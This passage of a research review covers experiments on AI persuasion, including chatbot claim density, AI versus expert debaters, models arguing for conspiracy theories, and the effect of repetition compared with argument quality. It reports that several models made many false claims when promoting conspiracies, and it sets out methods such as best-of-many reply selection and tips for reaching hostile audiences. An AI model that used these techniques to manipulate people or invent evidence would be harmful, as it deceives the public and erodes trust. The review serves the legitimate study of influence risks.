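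Studies with larger groups can vary the share of AI participants. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compares networks of 200 people with networks of 100 people and 100 Grok-4-Fast agents. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment with 127 people in which the AI share of a group ranged from zero to 75 per cent. Participants had to arrive at shared descriptions, which is a matter of convention more than belief, and the 75 per cent condition included only six people.

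Being surrounded by AI accounts doesn't necessarily change opinions much. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025), people used a simulated platform populated by AI agents, which they rated as fairly realistic. Their average attitude to a universal basic income went from 3.12 to 2.99, a change small enough to come from answering the same question twice. By contrast, *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) placed personalised bots in small networks of people and found that the bots could make beliefs more accurate. An AI account can therefore influence people through what it tells them, without many other accounts supporting it.

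Much may depend on whether people recognise the accounts as artificial. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews earlier experiments on whether people conform to a group of robots. The results were mixed: one experiment found no significant conformity, another found conformity, and a third found it in children but not in adults. This uncertainty would not apply to a swarm of AI accounts as long as people believed they were human.

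Getting participants' attention is a problem even in a purpose-built experiment. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) uses data from a test platform where bots that learned from experience ran influence campaigns on four topics. Of the 225 people recruited, 86 actively used the platform and 32 took part daily, so the bots had no chance to influence most of the recruits.

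Simulations made up entirely of AI agents are a poor substitute for experiments with people, though they would be cheaper. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) showed people three comments from their peers and gave the same comments to AI agents, each assigned one participant's profile and starting opinion. The participants' opinions moved only slightly, on average towards more balanced positions, and the agents struggled to reproduce these changes. Success in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that a real AI swarm would persuade the public.

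## Experiments on the persuasiveness of AI arguments

In these experiments, one chatbot makes many different claims to one person, mostly once each, whereas a network of fake accounts spreads one claim through many speakers. Volume here therefore means claim density. The experiments usually measure agreement with a policy or belief in a conspiracy theory, right after a single conversation.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

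In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest study, which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers varied the models' size, instructions, information about the participant, and post-training (any training after the initial training on a large body of text). The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect, in points on the 0 to 100 agreement scale.

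| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
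| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the listener. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method, which an operator without much money could also use, raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

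Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that future gains in persuasiveness will probably depend more on post-training and instructions than on model size or personalisation. Size made a difference of more than 6 points across the range of models they tested. But another tenfold increase would be expensive, and it would add less than half the difference in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o that are thought to be the same size.

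The researchers compared eight instructions to the AI, and the instruction to use facts and evidence had the largest effect, at 10.6 points against 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, a technique that relies on listening and sharing experiences, both did worse than the basic instruction. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, and claim density explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. The researchers didn't set the number of claims directly, so something else that changed along with it could explain part of the gain.

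Chatbots made less accurate claims as they became more persuasive. An automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62 per cent as accurate when the model's instructions stressed facts and evidence, and 78 per cent otherwise. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

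The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

If persuasion depends on how many claims a persuader can supply, a chatbot should out-persuade even skilled people, because they can't type as fast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, then exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, without being told which it was.

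| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

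The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues for all the human persuaders and competed for a top prize of £1,000. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI average.

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made about 54 per cent more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

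An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders (g = 0.02, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Its search ended in May 2025, so it covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of its 12 estimates came from single written messages, where a chatbot's speed gives it no advantage because people can take their time writing.

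Some of the older studies used live conversation, and results differed widely between studies. Hölbling and colleagues found signs that AI does better in conversation than in single messages once other features are taken into account, but they estimated the effects of five such features from only 12 results. The newer experiments combined stronger models, live conversation and instructions to supply facts, so comparing them with the older studies can't show which of these gave AI its lead.

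### Human length and human speed

The most direct evidence on volume comes from a version of the AI that the researchers restricted to shorter, slower replies. Debaters in the first experiment had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to reply, while the unrestricted AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The researchers held the restricted AI to about 55 words per message and 92 seconds per reply.

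The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one, although participants stayed for about the same number of turns with both. The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one.

Changes in participants' ratings of their partner fit this drop. Ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well the partner understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well (R² = 0.89, where 1 is perfect prediction).

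That relationship is logarithmic, like the one Hassan and Barber found for repetition, so each extra claim adds less than the one before. Going from 37 claims to 12 halves the number about 1.6 times, so the 4.2-point loss is roughly 2.6 points per halving.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of claims, because the restriction also changed length and speed. The tie with the debaters also fits the claim-density account less well than it first appears. The reported gain from coaching implies that debaters made about 4.6 claims per conversation afterwards, well under half as many as the restricted AI. If each doubling of claims adds 2.6 points, the AI should have been more than 3 points ahead. Their total word counts were much closer, at about 350 for the restricted AI and 280 for the debaters.

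The researchers found that, across conversations, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. When they compared human and AI persuaders who made equal numbers of claims, the humans were 1.4 points more persuasive, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Claim density probably explains much of the AI's advantage, but a skilled debater may persuade people more with each claim than the AI does.

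Chatbots also seem to be making more factual claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment that reused the persuasion instructions and 60 of the policy positions from the 2025 study. The chatbot made 2.01 factual claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study. The most likely reason is that the model was newer, although nobody compared the models under controlled conditions.

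### Why more claims might persuade

Someone who hears 37 different claims against a policy can get 37 reasons to oppose it, rather than the one reason they would get from hearing a single claim 37 times. They also repeatedly encounter the idea that the policy is bad, because every claim supports that conclusion. Automatic counting may also treat one point worded in two ways as two claims. No experiment described here separates the effect of new reasons from the effect of repeating the conclusion.

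*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives three possible explanations for the effect of claim density, but its data can't show which is right. One is that each claim adds a little evidence of its own. If so, restating a claim should add nothing, except through the familiarity that produces the illusory truth effect.

More claims might also make it likelier that a person hears the one argument that matters to them. Suppose that each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being that argument. The chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is then:

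1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 46 per cent for 12 claims and 85 per cent for 37. Each additional claim adds less than the one before, as in the data. Repeating a claim that had already failed would not help here either.

Finally, the number of arguments might itself persuade people, as it did the less involved students in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment. Restatements could then work as well as new claims, as long as listeners took them for further arguments. Of the possible explanations for the results on claim density, this one would most strongly support the effectiveness of AI-generated repetition. Testing it would require conversations of equal length in which the chatbot either made new points or reworded old ones.

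### Removing the facts

Experiments on conspiracy theories have varied the content of the argument more directly. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. An AI then argued against the theory, either in a standard conversation or in one with a single feature changed. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and the second had 903.

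| Version | Average fall in belief (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to avoid facts and reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
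| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | 11.8 |
| Conversation on an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Only removing facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI still said the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

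The other versions may have differed somewhat, because the first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points. For example, the 9.1-point fall in the version with the warning is compatible with a modest reduction in persuasion, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing an intent to persuade does reduce persuasion.

The version with short replies counts against the idea that more claims always persuade more. It halved the number of words and cut claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation, yet belief fell at least as much as with the standard version, though the plausible range for the difference runs from 1.5 points less persuasion to 6.9 points more.

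At 0.30 points per claim, the rate in the 2025 study, losing 8.5 claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points, which is outside that range. At 2.6 points per halving, it should have reduced the effect by about 1.5 points, which is at the edge of the range. The rates come from British policy questions and different methods of counting claims, so they may not apply to conspiracy theories. Still, the result suggests that a few relevant facts can produce most of the effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that having the right counterevidence may matter more than having a lot of it.

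### One message instead of a conversation

Most people who see AI content in a feed never talk to its author, so the effect of a single message matters for mass campaigns. In *Just the Facts*, one message that answered a participant's stated reasons had about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation (plausible range 58 to 101 per cent). But the AI wrote that message after the participant had set out the belief and the evidence for it, so it was personal in a way that an ordinary post cannot be.

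In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger gap between conversations and generic messages. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and one by GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved opinions by 2.9 and 3.6 points more, so a message alone had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, in which GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on what teachers should discuss in school. A generic message, a message tailored to the reader and a six-turn argument had similar effects, mostly between 2.5 and 4 points. The weakest and least consistent approach was a conversation in which the AI drew out people's own reasons for change and offered no new information.

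The conflict may be smaller than it seems. Argyle and colleagues kept the core arguments much the same in each version, so their conversations may have added turns without adding many new points. In the 2025 study, longer conversations gave the AI room to make more claims. If that explains the difference, a long message with the same facts could be nearly as persuasive as a conversation, if people read it.

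### Arguing for a falsehood

An AI has more true facts to use when it corrects a false belief than when it spreads one, such as a false claim about a vaccine. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether this matters in an experiment with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it.

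| Model | Change in belief, AI arguing for the theory | Change in belief, AI arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
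| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

GPT-4o changed people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as much when it argued for the theory as when it argued against it. The experiments had no group that discussed another topic, but *Just the Facts* included such a group, and belief barely changed in it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the exception among the newer models. It mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among people it had been told to convince.

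Telling GPT-4o to stay accurate cut the gain in belief in the theory by roughly two-thirds. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, but the effect was also about a third smaller when it did. The number of relevant factual claims hardly changed, averaging 12.6 per conversation without the instruction and 12.0 with it. This suggests that the content of the claims matters as well as their number, at least when the conclusion is false.

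This seems to contradict the expert-persuader experiments, where accurate and inaccurate claims predicted persuasion about equally well. The subject matter may explain the difference. A chatbot can find many true points on either side of a policy question, so it loses little persuasiveness by being accurate. For a conspiracy theory, it may have to invent the most convincing evidence. Accurate claims can still mislead. The truthful version of GPT-4o raised belief by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

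People are poor at noticing invented evidence during a conversation. In the expert-persuader experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants thought the partner had made things up (r = 0.05). When a second AI rebutted the unsafeguarded model's false claims immediately after the conversation, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended below its starting level. The experiment doesn't show what would happen to people who heard the correction months later or never heard it.

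### How long the effect lasts

Persuasion from a conversation fades, but some of it can last for months. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In the experiment by Henderson and colleagues, about a fifth of the truth effect from one earlier reading of a trivia statement remained after a month. The subjects and outcomes differ too much for a close comparison, but the effects of conversation don't seem to fade faster than those of repetition.

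The longest follow-up comes from the expert-persuader experiments. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect immediately afterwards | Effect five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

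The AI's advantage shrank to 1.5 points. An effect that lasts this long is unlikely to be only politeness towards the researchers, but it is modest for 14 minutes of close attention. Changes in beliefs about conspiracies may last longer than changes in opinions about policy. Costello and colleagues note in *Just the Facts* that the effect in an earlier debunking experiment had changed little after two months.

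Repetition might help even a good argument, because the argument's effect fades. A second conversation might restore the lost effect or add to what remains. The paper on the expert experiments lists this as a question for future work, and most experiments so far have tested only one conversation. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides some of the data needed to answer the question, with records of 770 Italian adults who had persuasive conversations with AI in four separate waves.

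### Opinions and actions

Claim density predicts changes of opinion much better than it predicts action. In their 2026 petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they had learned. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, reported learning correlated at 0.87 with the change in support and at −0.15 with the change in signing. The second experiment gave almost the same result.

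No single strategy stood out for getting people to act. A chatbot that could combine every strategy gained 23.7 signatures per hundred people, while one that helped people plan when and how to sign gained 21.2. Even facts about the issue, the weakest of the eight strategies, gained 16.2. Because the choice of strategy made so little difference, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to AI-driven action may be getting people to engage at all.

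Information can still prompt action if it is about what the action will achieve. In the last of the expert-persuader experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. The AI was instructed to explain what individual donations accomplish. It raised donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus, compared with 6.6 per cent for the canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

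People's public statements can also differ from their beliefs. In the conspiracy experiments, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after talking to the AI. When the AI argued against a theory, the share of participants who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the AI argued for a theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with every model, even though three of the models greatly increased private belief. People may be more careful with a doubtful claim when their reputation is at stake. A campaign that relies on people to repeat a falsehood could therefore spread it less than the change in their beliefs suggests.

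### Paid attention

All of these experiments took place in surveys, with volunteers who in most cases were paid. Participants read long messages, replied to them and had few distractions. Many participants in the expert-persuader experiments were also recruited for several sessions, though the AI had an advantage in the first session too. People who would never choose to discuss politics with a stranger may respond differently, and so may people who hear the other side's case the same day.

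These conditions probably favour argument over repetition. A chatbot needs several minutes of someone's attention to deliver 37 claims, while a familiar sentence can seem truer after a few seconds of reading. Participants in the 2025 study could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. This shows that people who agree to discuss politics with a chatbot tend to keep going, but it doesn't show how many would start such a conversation without being paid.

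## Experiments that vary repetition and message quality together

Few experiments vary both how often people encounter a message and how good the message is. Those that do allow the two effects to be compared on the same people, subject and scale. Most predate generative AI and used students as participants. They usually vary repetition by presenting the same message one to five times in a single sitting. Some vary quality by changing the strength of the arguments, and others by changing the credibility of the source.

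### Strong and weak arguments

Cacioppo and Petty first tested repetition on its own. In 1979 they had students listen to the same persuasive message one, three or five times in a row, and agreement rose and then fell. Florida International University's *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?* describes the second of their two experiments, in which 193 students heard a case for spending more on their university. Some heard that fees would stay the same and others that fees would go up by $70 a quarter. Afterwards the students listed their thoughts. Objections became rarer with moderate repetition and then more common again, while irrelevant thoughts kept increasing. Both versions were well argued, so the experiment shows only that even a strong message becomes less persuasive when repeated too often.

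Their 1989 experiment added weak arguments. Students heard either a strong or a weak case for a compulsory final-year exam, once or three times. *The Effects of Personal Relevance and Repetition on Persuasive Processing* (Claypool, Mackie and colleagues, 2004) reports that the strong case was only marginally more persuasive than the weak one after one hearing but clearly more persuasive after three. That fits their view that the first few repetitions help people think.

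In *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, Garcia-Marques and Mackie (2001) had 120 students hear a message against pollution controls zero, one, two or four times while rating things like the speaker's pitch. The students then read the message and gave an opinion. Strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones if they had not heard the message before, but a single earlier hearing removed the difference. Garcia-Marques and Mackie suggest that a familiar message feels safe to process without much thought. The evidence is thin because the key result (p < 0.043) is significant only on a one-sided test.

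Claypool and colleagues suspected that the two teams disagreed because students care about exams and not about acid rain. In their first experiment, 85 students heard the exam message once or three times. Repetition widened the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments among students who believed their own university was considering the exam, and closed it among those who thought the message didn't affect them. However, one group was told that a faculty committee wrote the message and the other that high-school pupils did, so credibility could explain part of the result. In a second experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by telling 63 students that the exam would start either next year or in ten years. Repetition again narrowed the gap for students who were told ten years, but it did not reliably widen it for those who were told next year.

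In these two experiments, message quality affected attitudes more than repetition did on average. Strong messages moved attitudes by 2.55 points on a nine-point scale in the first experiment and 3.25 in the second, while weak messages moved them by 0.38 and 0.25. Repetition had no reliable average effect in either experiment, because it made some messages more persuasive but not others.

### When familiarity helps a weak argument

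*The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments* (Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, 2009) looked at single arguments instead of whole messages. Students spent five or six seconds reading each argument in favor of the exam, then rated how much they agreed with those arguments and with new ones. The first experiment had 39 participants and used a seven-point scale, and the second had 52 and used a six-point scale.

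| Experiment and stake | Strong minus weak | Repeated minus new, strong arguments | Repeated minus new, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, no personal stake | 1.67 | 0.79 (both kinds together) | |
| First, personal stake | 1.47 | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| Second, no personal stake | 0.49 | 0.47 (both kinds together) | |
| Second, personal stake | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

One repetition raised agreement with both weak and strong arguments among students with no stake, but only with strong arguments among students with a stake. Argument quality mattered about twice as much as repetition in one of the two no-stake groups, about as much in the other, and roughly four times as much among students with a stake.

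Moons and colleagues explain the pattern with the equations that Begg and colleagues used for source memory. They replace the chance of remembering the source with C, the chance that someone weighs an argument and judges it correctly. F is the chance that someone who doesn't do so agrees anyway. The chance of agreement is C + (1 − C) × F for a strong argument and (1 − C) × F for a weak one.

In the second experiment, C was 0.16 for students with no stake and 0.32 for those with one. F was 0.56 for new arguments and 0.67 for repeated ones. Putting these averages into the equations gives the following rates of agreement:

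| Stake | Weak, new | Weak, repeated | Strong, new | Strong, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Personal | 38% | 46% | 70% | 78% |

By these figures, careful thought lowers agreement with weak arguments but barely reduces how much they gain from repetition, whereas in the ratings that gain nearly vanished. C is the gap in agreement between strong and weak arguments, so it would have risen with repetition if repetition helped only the strong ones. Moons and colleagues found that C changed only with personal stake. Careful thought's protection against repeated weak arguments therefore shows up on the full rating scale, but not reliably when the ratings are reduced to "agree" or "disagree".

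The statistics are another reason for caution. Claypool's team and Moons's team each ran two experiments in which the effect of repetition depended on both stake and argument quality. In three of the four, the p-value for this pattern was between 0.04 and 0.05, and Claypool's groups had only eight to eleven people each. All the participants in the four experiments attended the same Californian university. The finding that stake matters is plausible and fits the elaboration likelihood model, but a large modern replication could easily find a weaker effect.

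The size of the quality effect also depends on how the researchers wrote the arguments. They made the weak ones specious and tested them in advance to confirm that people found them less convincing. An AI system asked to argue for a position would rarely produce arguments that weak. The gap between a good AI argument and an average one is probably much smaller than the gap in these experiments, so repetition would account for a larger share of the total effect.

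### Trusted and distrusted sources

Experiments with students in Oslo and Mannheim compared the effects of repetition and source credibility. They followed the usual truth-effect design, with no sources shown in the exposure phase. In the judgment phase, participants rated statements from 1 to 6, with a source beside most or all of them. In Oslo, the sources were expert bodies or unknown members of the public. In Mannheim, they were well-known German news outlets or invented ones, and the statements looked like Facebook posts.

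| Participants | Gain from the more credible source | Gain from one repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 students, Oslo | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 64 participants, Mannheim | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 80 participants, Mannheim | 0.28 | 0.54 |

The source mattered more than repetition in the first two experiments and less in the third. The two effects added together in all three, so repetition had about the same effect whether the source was credible or dubious. In the third experiment, people rated repeated headlines from invented outlets as truer than new headlines from trusted ones.

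The researchers suggest that sources stood out more in the first two experiments because some statements had none. Unlike the first two, the third experiment included headlines with one detail changed since the first reading, such as Italy instead of Turkey as the main producer of hazelnuts. Participants rated these altered headlines 0.23 points below new ones. Whichever version they read first made the other seem less true. That gives an advantage to a campaign that gets its version out before the correction, even if it repeats itself no more often than its opponents do.

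These results favour repetition in one respect, because participants judged each statement only a few minutes after seeing it. A longer delay would have weakened the effect of repetition but not the effect of the source, which participants could see as they made their judgments.

### Receptive and hostile audiences

The same message can seem strong to one person and weak to another, so repetition may divide an audience. So and Song tested this in *Two faces of message repetition* with 845 people and five messages about limiting climate change. Repeated exposure made the messages easier to process, less tiring and more persuasive for people who favoured the position, but had the opposite effects on people who opposed it.

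Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned* distinguishes the groups by their attitude towards scientific authority, while So and Song's own summary distinguishes them by how favourable they were towards what the messages advocate. The two probably overlap, but they suggest different remedies. A campaign could avoid distrust of scientists by choosing another speaker, but opposition to the policy would be harder to avoid. The researchers also could not assign people to be favourable or hostile, so another difference between the groups, such as interest in the subject, might explain the result.

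Experiments on climate-sceptical claims seem to contradict this. In experiments with 52 and 120 people, at least 90 per cent of whom endorsed climate science, one repetition made sceptical claims seem truer even to the endorsers. ANU's *‘Fuel to the fire’* adds that this happened even when people could later identify the claim as supporting the other side.

The difference probably comes from what people read and what they had to judge. Readers feel little pressure from a single sentence among many others, and they judged only whether it seemed true. A message urging people to support a policy is obviously meant to persuade, and repeating it gives opponents another reason to resist. If so, an operator trying to reach a hostile audience would do better to repeat small factual claims than the conclusion.

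### Three rounds of biased content

The largest effects of repeated exposure come from Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*. They used imitations of Google's search engine, Twitter and Amazon's Alexa to present content biased towards one of two candidates. In the Alexa experiment, participants chose two questions from a list of five and heard answers that favoured one candidate. They completed three rounds, with new questions each time, and stated their voting intention before the first round and after each one.

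The researchers measure the effect as "vote manipulation power". If p people choose the favoured candidate beforehand and p′ choose that candidate afterwards, then:

vote manipulation power = (p′ − p) / p × 100

For the voice assistant, this figure rose from 72.1 per cent after one round to 91.2 after two and 98.6 after three. The last figure means that the favoured candidate's support almost doubled, not that 98.6 per cent of people changed their minds. The measure depends heavily on the starting point. In a group of 100, a candidate who gains ten voters scores 100 per cent if they started with 10 supporters, but only 20 per cent if they started with 50.

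The shares of people choosing the favoured candidate are easier to interpret. The published percentages and test statistics imply the following:

| Simulated platform | Candidates | Before | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Trump and Clinton | 48% | 55% | 57% | 59% |
| Twitter | Morrison and Shorten | 51% | 77% | 83% | 87% |
| Voice assistant | Morrison and Shorten | 46% | 80% | 88% | 92% |

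The participants were Americans choosing between Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, who competed to be prime minister of Australia in 2019. Epstein and colleagues excluded anyone who knew much about Australian politics, and participants' average familiarity with each man was below 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. Before the first round, they knew little more about the candidates than what they had read in a biography of about 120 words, so two favourable answers made up a large part of their evidence. They had no party loyalty to overcome and nothing to lose from a wrong choice. Because they had to pick one candidate, even a slight preference counted as a full vote.

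Some preferences were more than slight, however. On a separate scale from −5 to 5, support for the favoured candidate rose by 3.18 points after three rounds with the voice assistant. The rise was only 0.60 points with Trump and Clinton, whom participants rated at about 8 for familiarity, even though the experiment excluded people who had already decided how to vote. Familiarity probably explains much of this difference, but the search engine also gave people access to pages supporting both sides.

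These experiments also don't show the effect of repeating a single claim. Every biased tweet was different, and every voice-assistant round offered new questions. Only the search engine reused material, with a third of the results in the second round and two-thirds in the third carried over from earlier rounds. Participants received more reasons for the same conclusion, as they do from a chatbot that makes many claims. To separate the effect of repetition from the effect of additional reasons, the experiment would need a group that heard the same two answers three times.

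Even with new material, the first round produced 63 per cent of the final gain on the search engine and a little over 70 per cent on the other two platforms. Some slowdown was unavoidable once 80 per cent of people favoured the candidate, but gains also slowed on the search engine, where many voters were still undecided.

### A common scale

Because so few experiments vary both factors, one might compare the large studies of each by converting their results to the same unit. Ye and colleagues put the effect of repeating a headline at g = 0.17. In the expert-persuader experiments, an AI conversation moved opinions by about 12.9 points out of 100. The conversion can use the standard deviation of voting preferences measured before the first round in the experiments by Epstein and colleagues. It was 2.6 to 2.8 on a scale from −5 to 5, or 26 to 28 points out of 100.

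With a standard deviation of 27 points, the headline effect is about 4.6 points and the conversation's effect is about 0.48 standard deviations. The conversation's effect then appears nearly three times as large as that of one repetition.

This calculation overstates the effect of repetition. Truth-effect researchers usually average each person's ratings over many statements before calculating the spread, and averages vary much less than single answers. In the Mannheim experiment with 64 people, the standard deviations for new and repeated headlines were 0.43 and 0.52 on the six-point scale, or about 9 and 10 points out of 100. With that spread, a g of 0.17 equals about 1.6 points, and the conversation looks eight times as powerful as repetition.

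The order reverses if Hassan and Barber's second experiment is used for repetition instead. In that experiment, 27 exposures raised the truth ratings of trivia by 1.23 points on a scale that spans five, or about 25 points out of 100, nearly twice the effect of the conversation. Neither ranking is strong evidence of what would happen to a single vaccine claim, because belief in trivia and opinions on policy are different outcomes. The repetition experiments also compare the same person's ratings of repeated and new statements, while the conversation experiments compare people who talked to a persuader with people who did not.

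The experiments that vary both factors avoid these problems, and in most of them quality matters at least as much as one repetition. They cannot show whether ten or twenty repetitions would matter more than a good argument, because none of the experiments that compared strong and weak arguments used more than four earlier hearings.

### Repetition over days

Campaigns also spread their messages over time, but most of these experiments do not. An exception is Johnson and Watkins's 1971 sleeper-effect experiment, which also included a credible source. Four weeks later, repetition had helped the attitude change last, mainly when the source was credible. Repetition and quality seem to support each other over time, at least when quality means a trusted speaker.

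Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, varied how many advertisements about distracted driving people saw each day for nearly two weeks. Compared with control messages, the advertisements made people think more about the subject and feel more pressured. People also grew angrier with each exposure, but their attitudes did not change. Most probably disapproved of distracted driving already, which left little room for improvement, so a new claim might have persuaded more people.

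None of the experiments described here repeated AI-written messages of differing quality over several days. It is therefore unclear whether an AI system that gave people a new argument each morning would avoid the irritation that Skurka and Keating observed, or whether people would object to the daily pressure however good the arguments were.

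## Field experiments with heavy or repeated exposure

Outside the laboratory, people can ignore a message, and rival messages compete with it. Researchers can still randomly assign who receives a message, and some of these experiments have lasted months. Volume here means the number of exposures each person receives over days, weeks or months. Only the text-message research controlled how often each person saw the same claim.

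### Trivia by text message

Fazio, Pillai and Patel (2022), in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, texted Americans five trivia statements a day for 15 days. Participants earned five cents for each reply rating how interesting a statement was. The next day, 435 of them rated the truth of ten key statements from 1 to 6. They had seen each of these ten statements 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, counting the final survey.

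Each doubling of the number of sightings raised the truth rating by about 0.25 points, so a statement seen 16 times gained about one point over a statement seen once. (The paper describes the 0.25 as the gain per unit of natural logarithm, but its coding of the variable makes one unit a doubling.) This gain is very close to the 0.23 points per doubling that best fits Hassan and Barber's laboratory results. Repetition raised the ratings of true and false statements equally. In the fitted model, a false statement seen 16 times scores about 4.4, slightly above the 4.3 for a true statement seen once.

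Spreading the texts out made no detectable difference, although laboratory researchers had expected spaced repetition to work better. The texts that came on consecutive days continued until the day before the survey, while the last spaced text came up to eight days before it, so recency may have hidden an advantage of spacing.

The experiment shows that the effect of repetition persists through two weeks of ordinary distraction. It provides less evidence about whether the effect withstands opposition, because nobody argued against the statements, and participants had agreed to receive them and were paid to answer. Fazio and colleagues also point out that the texts resembled WhatsApp messages more than posts in a scrolling feed, and that real misinformation is more emotional than trivia.

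*Repeatedly seeing headlines of wrongdoing reduces perception of moral offense* (Somers, 2023) reports a later text-message experiment that used headlines about corporate wrongdoing. People were more likely to believe the headlines they had seen repeatedly, but they also judged the wrongdoing in them less unethical. A campaign that repeats a scandal to make people angry could therefore make them more likely to believe it but less angry about it.

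### Television advertising and its decay

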